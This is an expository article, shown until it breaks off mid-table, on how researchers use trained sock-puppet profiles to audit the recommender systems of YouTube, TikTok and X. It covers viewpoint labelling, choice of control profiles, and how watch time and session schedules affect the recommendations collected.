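# Trained user profiles in audits of recommender systems: viewpoint, session length and the number of views before personalisation appears

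## What a trained profile is and why auditors use one

A trained profile is an account or browser that researchers control and have given a watch history. They use it to study a recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees on a platform such as YouTube, TikTok or X. The researchers decide what the profile watches, record what the platform then recommends to it, and compare this with what other profiles receive. Papers usually call such a profile a trained sock puppet, and the study a sock puppet audit. An untrained profile has no watch history. Much of this research began with public worry that platforms recommend increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or extreme material to people who have already watched some.

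### From a watch history to a recommendation

X is the easiest platform to describe, because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces that code from the user's timeline back to its sources. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others that fit a model of the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a final step mixes the top-ranked posts with advertisements. TikTok says its system works in a similar way, using the videos a person has viewed, liked or shared to calculate a prediction score for each candidate and putting the highest-scoring videos in that person's feed.

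Watch history matters because the recommender's predictions depend on it. YouTube lists it among its main signals, along with searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, and says its system compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers to find more videos to suggest. Someone who has watched several videos doubting climate change may therefore get more of what similar viewers watched, without searching for it.

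A surface is a place where a platform shows recommendations. YouTube's homepage is a grid of videos. A sidebar beside the playing video lists suggestions, including an "up next" video that can start automatically. TikTok's For You page and YouTube's Shorts are feeds that the user scrolls through one short video at a time. Auditors often collect recommendations from several surfaces at once. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from Kyrgyzstan, recorded the homepage, sidebar, autoplay videos and search results.

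YouTube relies mainly on watch history to fill the homepage, but mainly on the video now playing to choose the next one. A profile's history can therefore have a strong effect on its homepage and a weak one on its sidebar. Signed-in users who have switched watch history off and have little earlier history get no homepage recommendations, only a search bar and a menu. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) starts every profile from an empty browser, so the first step is to watch a sports-related video.

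New users of most social media begin by choosing whom to follow. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok instead starts to infer interests from implicit signals, such as how long someone stays on a video. An auditor of TikTok therefore has to decide which videos a profile watches and for how many seconds.

### Studying a platform from outside

Independent researchers can rarely see inside a recommender system. They have black-box access, meaning they can supply inputs and observe outputs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write the recommender as an unknown function A(S, H). S stands for the attributes of an account that the platform can see or infer, such as age. H is the account's history, which contains every item the platform has shown it and every action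 that followed. The output is a probability distribution over content, so the same S and H can produce different recommendations. Each recommendation and the user's response to it become part of H and influence later recommendations, creating a feedback loop. There are far too many possible histories to test them all.

The methods for auditing recommender systems come from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial bias in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha to see whether the name alone changed how employers treated the applicant. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using audit studies on internet platforms and described five designs: reading the code, surveying or observing ordinary users,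 scraping the platform with automated queries, creating sock puppets, and recruiting people to act as testers.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a platform's code would tell auditors much, because a complex algorithm's behaviour also depends on its data. X's published code supports their view. It runs to roughly 615,000 lines, yet Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code, and that one dealt with news apps. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a route to non-public data, possibly including code, but for now almost all outside research works from outputs.

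Scraping is an easy way to collect a platform's outputs. Journalists at *The Atlantic* used it in 2014 to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. But a scraper does not behave like a user, so it is poorly suited to studying how a platform responds to a user's behaviour.

Auditors can study real users instead of trained profiles. Some researchers recruit a panel and record its members' browsing; others ask people to donate the data that a platform holds on them. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) points out that donated data come with consent and from a well-defined sample, though researchers must find enough volunteers and the platform may not cooperate. Companies can also run randomised experiments on their users. X has run one comparing its algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and Meta has run similar trials. Morosini and colleagues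 regard these experiments as the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but such experiments are rare, and the company decides whether they happen.

Sandvig and colleagues thought recruited testers were the most promising design and expected sock puppets to be unworkable in many important cases, largely because of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The legal outlook has since improved. Morosini and colleagues point to a 2018 decision in Sandvig v. Barr, which they read as allowing researchers to breach a platform's terms of service. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn that most platforms still forbid sock puppets in those terms, and that some may detect them and respond differently. But they also note that auditors using sock puppets need no cooperation from the platform and control exactly what each profile does.

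### Why the history has to be there

The first large audits of YouTube made little use of that control. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) used more than two million video and channel recommendations to test whether the platform led viewers from milder channels to the far right. It found that viewers could reach far-right videos through recommended channels but not through recommended videos. The recommendations were collected without a user history, so the data did not account for personalisation, as the paper acknowledges.

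Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who published another such audit in 2019, acknowledged the same limitation. Quartz reported that they nevertheless expected no "drastic difference" between an anonymous account and a logged-in one, based on descriptions by YouTube's developers. That is a defensible guess for the sidebar, given how much weight YouTube puts on the current video, but a poor one for the homepage.

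Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) compare the two audits in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*. About 5% of the recommendation paths that began at moderate channels led to extreme ones in the first audit, and 16% did in the second. Haroon and colleagues argue that both figures are probably too low, because untrained profiles never start the feedback loop between viewing history and recommendations. That is plausible, but neither audit compared trained with untrained profiles, which would settle the question.

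Studies of real users have the opposite problem. Their histories and recommendations are genuine, but the two are hard to separate. If a man who has watched twenty conservative commentators watches a twenty-first, YouTube may have recommended the video or he may have gone looking for it, and his watch history will be the same either way. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) points out that many panels record only what people clicked and not what the platform offered. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) recorded the offers as well, which helps a good deal, but those offers still depend on a history that the user chose.

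In autumn 2020, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues asked 1,639 American YouTube users to log in to their own accounts, gave each a randomly chosen starting video, and recorded the recommendations through a browser plug-in (*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, 2026). Some participants clicked on whatever interested them, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the first suggestion. Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants, but only in the group that chose freely, which suggests that the users' own choices produced the gap. The design is strong, but the researchers could randomly assign only the starting video and the rule, not the history that any recruited user already has.

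Trained profiles let researchers assign the history too. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, and call the method a "middle ground" between untrained profiles and real users. A trained profile has a history the platform can respond to, and it chooses what to watch by a fixed rule, called its script, so its taste cannot change along the way. If two profiles differ only in their histories and reliably receive different recommendations, the histories are the cause.

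The drawback of a trained profile is that someone has invented its behaviour. Sandvig and colleagues described sock puppets as "inventing false data", and worried chiefly about the law and about disturbing the platform. More recent critics worry about realism. Morosini and colleagues find scripted profiles "flat" and predictable, and have a language model choose each account's actions from a persona, a written description of a user. Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that auditors may feed a profile far more extreme material than any real person watches. An audit of this kind can therefore show what a viewer would be recommended after watching these videos in this way, but other data are needed to establish whether many such viewers exist.

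### Seed, collect, compare

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) reduces the procedure to three steps. Researchers first create profiles and give them a history, a phase called seeding. They then collect the recommendations each profile receives. Finally, they test statistically whether the recommendations differ between profiles.

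*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps in practice, using 68 accounts. Most had one topic, such as vaccination or the flat-earth theory, and one side of the argument. Seeding took a day, during which each account searched for phrases on its topic and watched the videos that matched its side. For the next 9 or 15 days, the accounts scrolled the For You page. A language model classified every video, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that fitted its assigned interests and skipped the rest. The researchers then measured how the mix of videos in the feed changed over time, with cooking as a neutral topic for comparison.

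Collecting recommendations takes more work in YouTube's sidebar, where the researchers pick a start video and follow a trail of suggestions from it. Chandio and colleagues found at least 40 suggestions beside each video. Following all of them for ten steps would mean 40 to the power of ten paths, about ten quadrillion. Each path would need its own profile, because every video watched changes the profile's history. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths and treated them as a sample of the whole.

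An audit most easily goes wrong when it compares profiles, because even identical profiles receive different recommendations. For example, two profiles that have each watched the same twenty left-leaning videos might each get a homepage of ten videos, with seven in common. The other three differ because of noise, which is the variation between the recommendations of profiles that researchers have treated identically. A control profile differs from the trained one only in the feature under test, which here is the subject of the videos watched. In this example, it has watched twenty cooking videos of similar length and is run at the same hour from the same city. If its homepage shares only three videos with that of a left-leaning profile, seven differ. Noise could account for three of those differences, so the evidence for personalisation is the other four. A researcher who had compared only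 one left-leaning profile with the cooking profile would have attributed all seven to politics.

Some of this noise has known sources. Platforms test new features on some of their users, servers in different regions may hold different versions of the index, and new uploads constantly change what can be recommended. Chandio and colleagues therefore ran their profiles from one location, kept each within seconds of its counterpart, and repeated every comparison with at least eight identical runs.

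The choice of control also determines how a difference between accounts can be interpreted. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained ten accounts on left-leaning channels and ten on right-leaning ones, and kept five untrained. If the left-leaning accounts differ from the untrained ones, their history has had some effect, but any history might have had the same effect. Attributing the effect to politics requires comparing the left-leaning accounts with the right-leaning ones.

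Auditors must decide which viewpoint a profile's watch history will express and which videos to use. They must also choose how many videos each profile watches, for how long and over how many sessions, and how many accounts to run. Chandio and colleagues observe that researchers often overlook how much such choices influence the recommendations they collect.

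## Giving a profile a viewpoint

A platform infers an account's viewpoint mainly from the videos the account watches, searches for or likes. To create a left-leaning profile, researchers therefore need to know which videos lean left. They either label a set of videos in advance or label videos as they appear, and then build the account's history from them.

### Scoring a video by its audience

Haroon and colleagues had about 400,000 different videos to label, too many to watch, so they inferred each video's politics from the people who had shared it on Twitter. They expressed this as the video's slant, a number from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

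To calculate it, they collected the tweets that mentioned a video and checked whether the authors of those tweets followed any of a list of prominent partisans, called landmarks, whose politics are well established. L is the number of liberal landmarks that these people follow, and C is the number of conservative ones. Then:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

The method assumes that people on Twitter tend to follow others who share their politics. Suppose the people who tweeted a video follow 21 conservative landmarks and 9 liberal ones. The slant is then (21 − 9)/(21 + 9), or +0.4. If they followed only conservative landmarks, it would be +1.

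Haroon and colleagues then sorted the scores into five bins, one for each type of profile they planned to run. When they published the audit in a journal in 2023, they kept the boundaries but renamed the bins.

| Slant | 2022 preprint | 2023 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.6 | left | very left |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | centre-left | left |
| −0.2 to +0.2 | centre | centre |
| +0.2 to +0.6 | centre-right | right |
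| +0.6 to +1 | right | very right |

The example video is centre-right under the first set of names and right under the second, so a "right" profile means something different in each version.

A video received a score only if it had more than 12 landmarks, so that a stray tweet could not determine its label. Near that minimum, chance can still change the label. A video with 8 conservative and 5 liberal landmarks has a slant of +0.23, which is centre-right, but if one of the conservatives had been a liberal, the slant would be +0.08, which is centre. The minimum also applies to landmarks rather than tweeters, so a single tweeter who followed 13 conservative landmarks could give a video a slant of +1.

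To check the scores, Haroon and colleagues took Twitter accounts that other researchers had placed on a scale from liberal to conservative and found the YouTube channels belonging to them. They ranked the channels by the average slant of each one's 100 most popular videos, then compared that ranking with the order on the Twitter scale. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

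That is a very good result, but it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The comparison list also comes from Twitter data, so a distortion common to both would not lower the correlation. The comparison also uses averages over 100 videos, in which errors on individual videos largely cancel out, but the audit depends on the individual scores. Haroon and colleagues later checked both channel and video scores against human judgements, which is a more relevant test for the audit.

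A Twitter audience can also mislead in ways that no minimum count will fix, because the formula doesn't account for why someone shared a video. If liberals share a conservative speech to mock it, its score moves left. A score near zero may mean that a bland report interests both sides equally, or that each side shares a furious one for its own reasons. Videos that hardly anyone tweets get no score, probably including many from small channels.

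Slant also measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme the video is. A mild sermon that only conservatives share would score +1. The preprint nevertheless treated a rise in slant over successive recommendations as evidence of radicalisation. The journal version added a measure based on lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. This was a clear improvement, because a channel can promote a conspiracy theory to an audience with any mix of political views.

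### One label per channel or one per video

Several earlier audits gave every video its channel's label. Haroon and colleagues point out that this put everything from CNN on the left. They plotted the slant of the 100 most popular videos on each of six well-known channels. Scores were fairly concentrated for Democracy Now! and One America News Network, which sit towards opposite ends of the spectrum, but widely spread for CNN and The Hill. The formula placed some anti-Obama and pro-Trump videos from CNN on the right.

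When an audit treats all CNN videos as left-wing and uses them to seed a left-wing profile, that profile will have watched some right-leaning videos, which blurs the contrast with a right-wing profile. The labelling also affects the measurement, because every CNN video the platform recommends counts as left-wing, whatever it contains.

The advantage of channel labels is that they cover many videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took political scores from a numerical map of about 7.5 million channels, which drew on an earlier map of communities on the discussion site Reddit. About 20% of the videos in their data still had no score, and the main analysis left them out. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with existing lists of left- and right-wing channels, and matched the judgements of paid online workers more than 80% of the time.

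Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by channel is imprecise and recommend scoring individual videos in future. The imprecision probably matters less in their study than it would in a study of mainstream news, because they were mainly interested in viewers of far-right channels. If One America News Network is typical, the videos on such channels are much more politically alike than CNN's.

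The two studies also use different cutoffs. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call a video far-right if its channel scores more than two standard deviations to the right of the average, which on their scale means above 0.16. Haroon and colleagues set a fixed boundary at +0.6 on a scale built from Twitter follows. A "far-right" history in one study may therefore contain quite different videos from a "very right" one in the other.

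### Slant, topic and stance

Many viewpoints that auditors care about are not positions on a left-right scale. A video offering proof that the earth is flat and a video debunking the idea have the same topic but differ in stance, which is whether a video supports or opposes a claim. Neither has an obvious slant. The Twitter formula would give both videos a score if enough people had tweeted them, but the scores would reflect the politics of the people sharing the videos, not the videos' stance on the shape of the earth.

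Confusing topic with stance can reverse a finding. Suppose a platform replaces a flat-earth believer's usual videos with debunking ones. An auditor who searches titles for "flat earth" will conclude that nothing has changed.

Pecher and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to label the topic and stance of videos in their TikTok audit. For each video, the software collected the author's name, the description and hashtags, and any text on the screen. Many TikTok videos have little or no useful description, so it also transcribed the audio with the speech-recognition model Whisper. GPT-4.1 then received all of this with a description of the account's assigned topic. It had to label the video's topic as the assigned topic, cooking or "other", and its stance as support or oppose.

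To test the labels, Pecher and colleagues collected 350 videos and labelled them by hand. The set had 50 videos on each of the four disputed topics, split evenly between the two stances, plus 50 on cooking and 100 on unrelated subjects.

| Subject | Correct topic | Correct stance |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | 98% | 100% |
| Vaccination | 95% | 90% |
| Climate change | 98% | 98% |
| US politics | 96.5% | 94% |

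The test of stance used only the 50 videos on each topic, so the 90% accuracy for vaccination means five mistakes. The mistakes were in videos that mixed the two stances, on which human labellers also agreed less often. Across the models tested, adding transcripts raised accuracy by an average of 2% for topic and 6% for stance. The larger gain for stance makes sense, because a caption often names the subject of a video while the speaker's opinion is only in the audio.

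These are good scores on a fairly easy test. Pecher and colleagues found the videos with plain searches such as "debunking flat-earth theory", and they acknowledge that they may have missed less straightforward ones. On-topic videos are also much rarer in a real feed than in the test set. All the model's mistakes about topic were false positives, in which it assigned a video to a topic it did not belong to. In the audit, the accounts interested in vaccination were shown about 10,000 videos, of which the model classed roughly 120 as being about vaccines. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated videos, about 100 of those 120 would have been errors. Checking a sample from the feed by hand would show how many were actually about vaccines.

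The definitions of the labels matter as much as the model's accuracy. In US politics, Pecher and colleagues use "support" for right-wing content and "oppose" for left-wing content, so stance there means political slant. The instructions assign "support" to anything "related to Trump, republicans, conservatives". Read literally, that would include an attack on Trump, although the 94% accuracy suggests that the model usually applied the labels as intended. On climate change, "oppose" covers people who deny that the planet is warming and people who object to policies such as the European Green Deal, even if they accept the science.

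The model has no neutral option, so it must assign a plain report of an election result to one side or the other. Because the same model chooses what an account watches and later classifies what TikTok recommends, a consistent error would affect both. If it classified satire of flat-earthers as sincere belief, the account would watch satire, TikTok would recommend more of it, and the audit would record the increase as flat-earth propaganda.

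### Four sources of a watch history

Haroon and colleagues trained each profile on 100 videos chosen at random from one of the five slant bins. The labelled pool contained 23,735 videos from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. Random selection is easy to repeat, and with thousands of profiles in each bin, the results do not depend on a handful of unusual videos.

A profile trained this way represents an unusual viewer, who watches only politics, always from the same part of the spectrum, and has no favourite channel. Haroon and colleagues tried two variations. In the first, they trained more than thirty profiles entirely on MSNBC and more than thirty entirely on Fox News. The first video on the homepage almost always matched the channel's politics, but only 23 of the 184 recommendations collected after MSNBC training came from MSNBC, and only 21 of the 176 after Fox News training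 came from Fox News. YouTube seems to have responded more to the political leaning of the history than to the channel. In the second, they trained profiles on a mix of 40% very-left, 20% centre and 40% very-right videos. Someone who watches only politics and splits it this evenly is presumably even rarer than a committed partisan. Recommendations to these profiles leaned heavily to the right, despite the balanced history.

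Hosseinmardi and colleagues built their profiles by replaying what real people had watched. Their data came from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 48,026 watched at least one YouTube video and 4,583 watched at least 140. The researchers took 24,871 stretches of 120 videos from this last group, starting at random points and taking more from people who had been in the panel longer.

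To find common patterns, they used the channel scores to put each video into one of five categories from far left to far right, then calculated what share of each history's news viewing fell into each category. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, sorted the histories into eight types that the paper calls archetypes. The centrist archetype accounted for about 66% of histories and the far-right one for 1.12%.

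The far-right archetype contained 144 histories from 90 people, about 1.1% of the 12,969 histories that included at least a minute of news and about 0.6% of all 24,871. The amount of far-right viewing varied within this group, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues divided it into low, medium and high. The high group had only 17 histories, and the researchers used all of them. A random sample of a few hundred histories might easily have contained none of those 17.

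Replaying panel members' viewing histories shows how common a type of viewer is more reliably than any other method. But the histories still represent a particular kind of person. Only about one in ten of the panel members who used YouTube watched enough to be included, and the data exclude viewing on phones. The far-right results also depend on 90 people, some of whom supplied more than one history.

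**Search-and-watch.** Researchers can instead have a profile search for videos that match its viewpoint, as Pecher and colleagues did. They wrote a few obvious searches for each topic and stance, asked GPT-4.1 to suggest more, and tried each one by hand because TikTok blocks some searches, particularly on climate change. Each account picked a search at random and passed the first 51 results to the model. The account then watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched its stance, and ran more searches until it had watched 25.

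Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, used searches to build profiles for an audit of abortion videos on YouTube. One profile searched for and watched feminist material, another anti-feminist material, a third medical lectures and a fourth conspiracy theories. Each watched between 70 and 130 videos and visited websites on its theme. Two more profiles started with no history. None of the four themes is a stance on abortion, so the design tests whether an interest in feminism, for example, affects recommendations on a related dispute. This is a harder test than whether a platform offers more of what someone has just watched.

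A search-and-watch profile behaves like a person who becomes curious about a claim and searches for it. Such people exist, but neither study has records of real behaviour from which to estimate how many. The method also mixes two signals, because YouTube bases recommendations on searches as well as viewing. If a searching profile receives more conspiracy videos, the searches themselves may be partly responsible. The platform's search engine also determines which videos the profile can choose from, so the watch history leans towards videos that the platform ranks highly.

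Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas instead of choosing a history, and had the language model GPT-4o decide how each would react to posts on X. Age, gender, race, education and location came from US Census figures, with age adjusted to reflect the platform's users. Political views came from a Pew Research Center typology that divides Americans into nine groups, from Faith and Flag Conservatives to the Progressive Left. One persona is a white man from Indiana, aged between 30 and 49, who attended college without finishing and belongs to the Populist Right. The model received this description along with Pew's account of the group.

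Drawing personas from population figures should make common kinds of people appear more often, but 14 personas are too few for this to work reliably. None of them is a Stressed Sideliner, Pew's name for a group with little interest in politics that makes up 15% of American adults. Fourteen random draws would miss a group of that size about one time in ten, so the omission is not surprising. But it leaves out the people whose feeds might be least political. Four of the 14 personas belong to the Outsider Left, which makes up only 10% of the public.

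Some of the combinations are also unusual. Morosini and colleagues chose each persona's political group according to age and gender but not race, education or location, all of which are related to politics. One persona is a man aged 50 to 64 in Alabama who belongs to the Progressive Left. Such men must exist, but a sample of 14 Americans would rarely include one.

A subtler problem is that Pew's descriptions describe groups rather than individuals. The one for the Ambivalent Right, for instance, includes the finding that 54% think abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A real member of that group has one opinion or the other, so the model has to pick one. The model's settings also kept randomness to a minimum, so it is likely to pick much the same opinion for all 80 planned accounts with the same persona.

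X does not have access to the persona's description. It has the account's birth date, display name and IP address, which hint at age, gender and location, but it has to infer the persona's politics mainly from the account's actions. The agents reacted to about 63% of posts, although they were instructed to react to only one in five. Most of these reactions were opening the replies, which people do both when they agree with a post and when they are appalled by it. Likes made up under 6% of all actions. A persona's politics may therefore be much clearer to the researchers than to the platform.

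### Obscure videos and undiluted politics

Videos that differ in viewpoint usually differ in other ways too, most obviously in popularity, and a recommender may be responding to one of those other differences. Chandio and colleagues compiled two sets of 32 videos on the same subjects. The fringe set came from Reddit communities for climate sceptics, flat-earthers and similar groups, and its videos averaged 25,000 views. For the mainstream set, the researchers searched YouTube for phrases such as "flat earth debunked" and took the most popular results, which averaged 5.9 million views.

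Chandio and colleagues did this deliberately to study the effect of popularity, but an auditor interested in conspiracy theories could easily end up with the same two sets by accident. Profiles trained on the fringe set later received less popular recommendations, even when both groups started from the same video. YouTube could have detected an interest in fringe ideas, but it could equally have detected a taste for obscure videos, whatever their content.

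An auditor can separate the effects of stance and popularity by varying them independently. Alongside obscure flat-earth videos and popular debunking ones, the auditor would need obscure debunking videos and flat-earth videos with millions of views. If recommendations change with stance while popularity stays the same, popularity cannot explain the change. Obscure debunking videos should be easy to find, but very popular flat-earth videos may be scarce. In that case, the auditor can at least compare stances among videos with few views.

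The same difficulty affects comparisons between topics. Pecher and colleagues added up TikTok's totals for the most common hashtags on each of their subjects. The sums were about 178 million for cooking, 31 million for US politics, 22 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. Cooking was meant to be a neutral comparison, but by this measure it is about 300 times as popular as flat earth. If TikTok recommends more videos about cooking than about flat earth, the reason may be that it has far more cooking videos.

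Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity cannot explain everything, since TikTok treated vaccines and US politics very differently despite their similar totals. This is a fair point about those two subjects, but the claim that flat earth and vaccines are similarly popular is harder to follow, as their totals differ by a factor of nearly 40.

A history made up entirely of political videos is also unlike most people's. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample, nearly half of the histories contained less than a minute of news in 120 videos, even though they came from people who used YouTube fairly heavily. A profile with 100 political videos in a row differs from an ordinary conservative's history in its political content, but much more in its lack of anything else.

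Such histories are a reasonable first test of whether a recommender responds to political viewpoint at all, because they provide the strongest signal available. A platform that does not respond to 100 consecutive right-wing videos is unlikely to respond to five scattered among football highlights and repair tutorials. But an auditor cannot assume that the effect will be as large for a viewer with the mixed history, because other interests compete for space in the feed. In TikTok accounts that Pecher and colleagues had seeded equally with cooking and a disputed topic, cooking soon crowded out the disputed topic almost entirely. A more realistic political profile would contain mostly non-political videos, and its control would have the same history with only the political videos replaced.

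### Fixing the viewpoint first

Whatever the source of the history, researchers should decide a profile's viewpoint before the profile has any contact with the platform. Morosini and colleagues explain that researchers often infer real users' politics from what those users watch or like, but these actions already depend partly on what the platform has recommended.

If a researcher assigns one profile to be conservative and another to be liberal before either has opened YouTube, recommendations cannot have influenced the assignment. They can influence it when the researcher sorts users by their watch history. For example, YouTube might by chance show several conservative videos to someone with no interest in politics. If he watches them, the researcher will classify him as a conservative and then find that conservatives receive conservative recommendations. This finding is circular, because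 the recommendations helped to create the group.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues faced a version of this problem even though their histories were already complete. They planned to train a profile on the first 60 videos of each history and use the last 60 for measurement. If they had sorted histories into archetypes using all 120, the far-right group would have consisted of people who were still watching far-right videos in the second half, so the selection would have determined the result in advance. They therefore used only the first 60 videos to choose the archetype. Some of the people they selected went on to watch less far-right material, as some real viewers do.

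The recorded histories reflect the recommendations that the original viewers received in 2021 and 2022. This does not undermine an experiment that replays them, because the new account follows a sequence fixed in advance. However, a far-right history records what someone watched while YouTube was suggesting videos to them, so it is not a pure record of that person's taste.

With search-and-watch and personas, the researchers fix the viewpoint, but the platform still influences the account's history. TikTok's search results determine which videos an account can choose from. On X, the agents chose whom to follow from the platform's own list of suggestions before the experiment began. Two accounts with the same assigned politics can therefore end up with different histories. The comparison still has to keep every account in its originally assigned group. Regrouping accounts by what they actually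 viewed, for example by moving a conservative persona that mostly read about sport into a non-political group, would bring the circularity back.

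## Watch time, session length and the state of the account

Once researchers have chosen a profile's videos, they must set its dose: the seconds spent on each video, the number of videos in a session, the number of sessions, and the time between them. Total viewing time doesn't capture all four. Two profiles can each watch for 50 minutes, one by playing the first 30 seconds of 100 videos in one sitting and the other by playing a single ten-minute video on each of five days. The platform has 100 choices to learn from in the first case and only five in the second.

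Auditors have made very different choices about how much of each video their profiles watch. In *It is just a flu*, an audit of pseudoscience on YouTube, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had their profiles watch half of every video. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments with accounts that played some videos four times. The table compares these designs with those of five other audits.

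| Audit | Platform | Time on each video or post | Planned viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | YouTube | 30 seconds | 100 videos |
| Papadamou and colleagues | YouTube | half its length | popular videos on the profile's theme |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube | half as long as the real viewer spent | 60 videos from a real history |
| Chandio and colleagues | YouTube | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its length | 32 videos |
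| Mosnar and colleagues | TikTok | 25% to 400% of its length | four runs of 250 videos, about a day apart |
| Pecher and colleagues | TikTok | all of it if it matched the account's interests, otherwise 1–2 seconds | 25 videos per interest, a day's wait, then about an hour a day for 9 or 15 days |
| Morosini and colleagues | X | as long as the language model took to respond | eight ten-minute sessions a day for 24 days |

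### Reasons for the numbers

Haroon and colleagues had a strong practical reason to keep views short. Their profiles watched 9.9 million videos during seeding. At 30 seconds each, that is about nine years of playback, which they could spread over many browsers running at once, whereas ten-minute views would have added up to nearly 190 years.

Haroon and colleagues' preprint justifies the choice of 30 seconds by citing *It is just a flu*, not by cost. Thirty seconds may be sensible, but the cited study does not support it, because Papadamou and colleagues watched 50% of each video and report no test of 30 seconds. They did test how many videos a profile has to watch, and arrived at 22. Haroon and colleagues may have had that result in mind, because the sentence with the citation also sets the number of videos at 100. The journal version repeats that sentence almost unchanged.

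Papadamou and colleagues say they kept the proportion of each video watched constant, and had the profiles like every video, because YouTube does not disclose how it scores a viewer's satisfaction with a video or how watch time affects that score. This makes the profiles comparable with one another, but it does not show whether watching 50% of a video has the same effect as watching 100%.

Watching a fixed proportion of each video distorts viewing because a few long videos can take up most of a profile's viewing time. Half of a four-minute clip is two minutes, while half of a two-hour lecture is an hour. Watching for a fixed number of seconds creates a different distortion, since thirty seconds may be the whole of a short clip but is less than half of one per cent of the lecture. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' rule of halving the real person's viewing time avoids both problems because it preserves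 the difference between a video that someone finished and one they abandoned. The rule assumes that the recommender responds to the relative rather than absolute time spent on each video.

The schedules on TikTok are based more closely on how real users behave. Pecher and colleagues chose an hour a day because the average user spends roughly that long on the platform. Their accounts waited a second or two before skipping an unwanted video, as a person would while deciding, because an instant skip might have looked automated and a longer pause might have looked like interest. They say preliminary experiments confirmed that 25 videos in a day were enough for seeding, but the main text gives no figures from those experiments.

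Both TikTok audits also included a pause to give the recommender time to take account of what the profile had done. Pecher and colleagues waited a day after seeding, and Mosnar and colleagues left about a day between runs. This is a reasonable precaution, but neither audit compared a day's pause with an hour's or with none. Researchers could test this fairly simply by seeding one group of profiles on Monday and an identical group on Tuesday, then measuring both at the same time on Tuesday evening. Measuring them at different times would confuse the effect of the pause with that of new uploads.

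A better-documented reason to spread measurement over several days is that the share of videos matching an account's interests can drop temporarily. In Pecher and colleagues' accounts seeded only with US politics, political videos soon made up about 60–80% of the feed. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, however, the share of videos that matched the accounts' interests fell to about 20% before recovering. An auditor who collected recommendations only on the third evening would have concluded that the seeding had barely worked.

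Morosini and colleagues do not explain why sessions lasted ten minutes, why there were eight a day or why they stopped after 24 days. They say they started on the day of the 2024 US election because interest in politics was high. They chose random start times to make the accounts harder to detect. Each day, four sessions used X's algorithmic feed and four used the chronological one, so only half of the planned viewing time was on the algorithmic feed.

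An account can also see far fewer posts than its schedule suggests. Eight sessions a day for 24 days makes 192 sessions, or 32 hours, per account. The 1,120 accounts recorded just over 200,000 post views in total, which is about 180 per account, or roughly one per planned session. Morosini and colleagues mention that temporary account locks interrupted some sessions, but this may not explain the whole gap.

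They also did not control the seconds spent on each post. A post stayed on the screen while GPT-4o decided what to do about it, even if it decided to ignore the post. If X treats a long pause as a sign of interest, the accounts may have signalled interest in posts that their personas would have scrolled past.

### Partial views on YouTube

Chandio and colleagues tested whether some of these shortcuts change the recommendations an auditor collects. In all the experiments described here, profiles first watched the mainstream set of 32 videos, a number chosen to exceed Papadamou and colleagues' 22. They then opened a popular start video and followed five paths of recommendations from it, each ten levels deep. The researchers joined the five paths into one tree and collected four trees for each condition.

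They compared the trees by the average number of views of the recommended videos, the variety of channels, and the similarity of titles and descriptions. For each measure, the effect of a change in method is the average difference between trees from different conditions minus the average difference between trees from the same condition. An effect of zero or less means that the change made no more difference than noise. For similarity the direction is reversed, so a negative effect means that trees from different conditions were less alike.

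| Comparison | Effect on views, in millions (95% interval) | Effect on similarity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of each video or 50% | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.00) |
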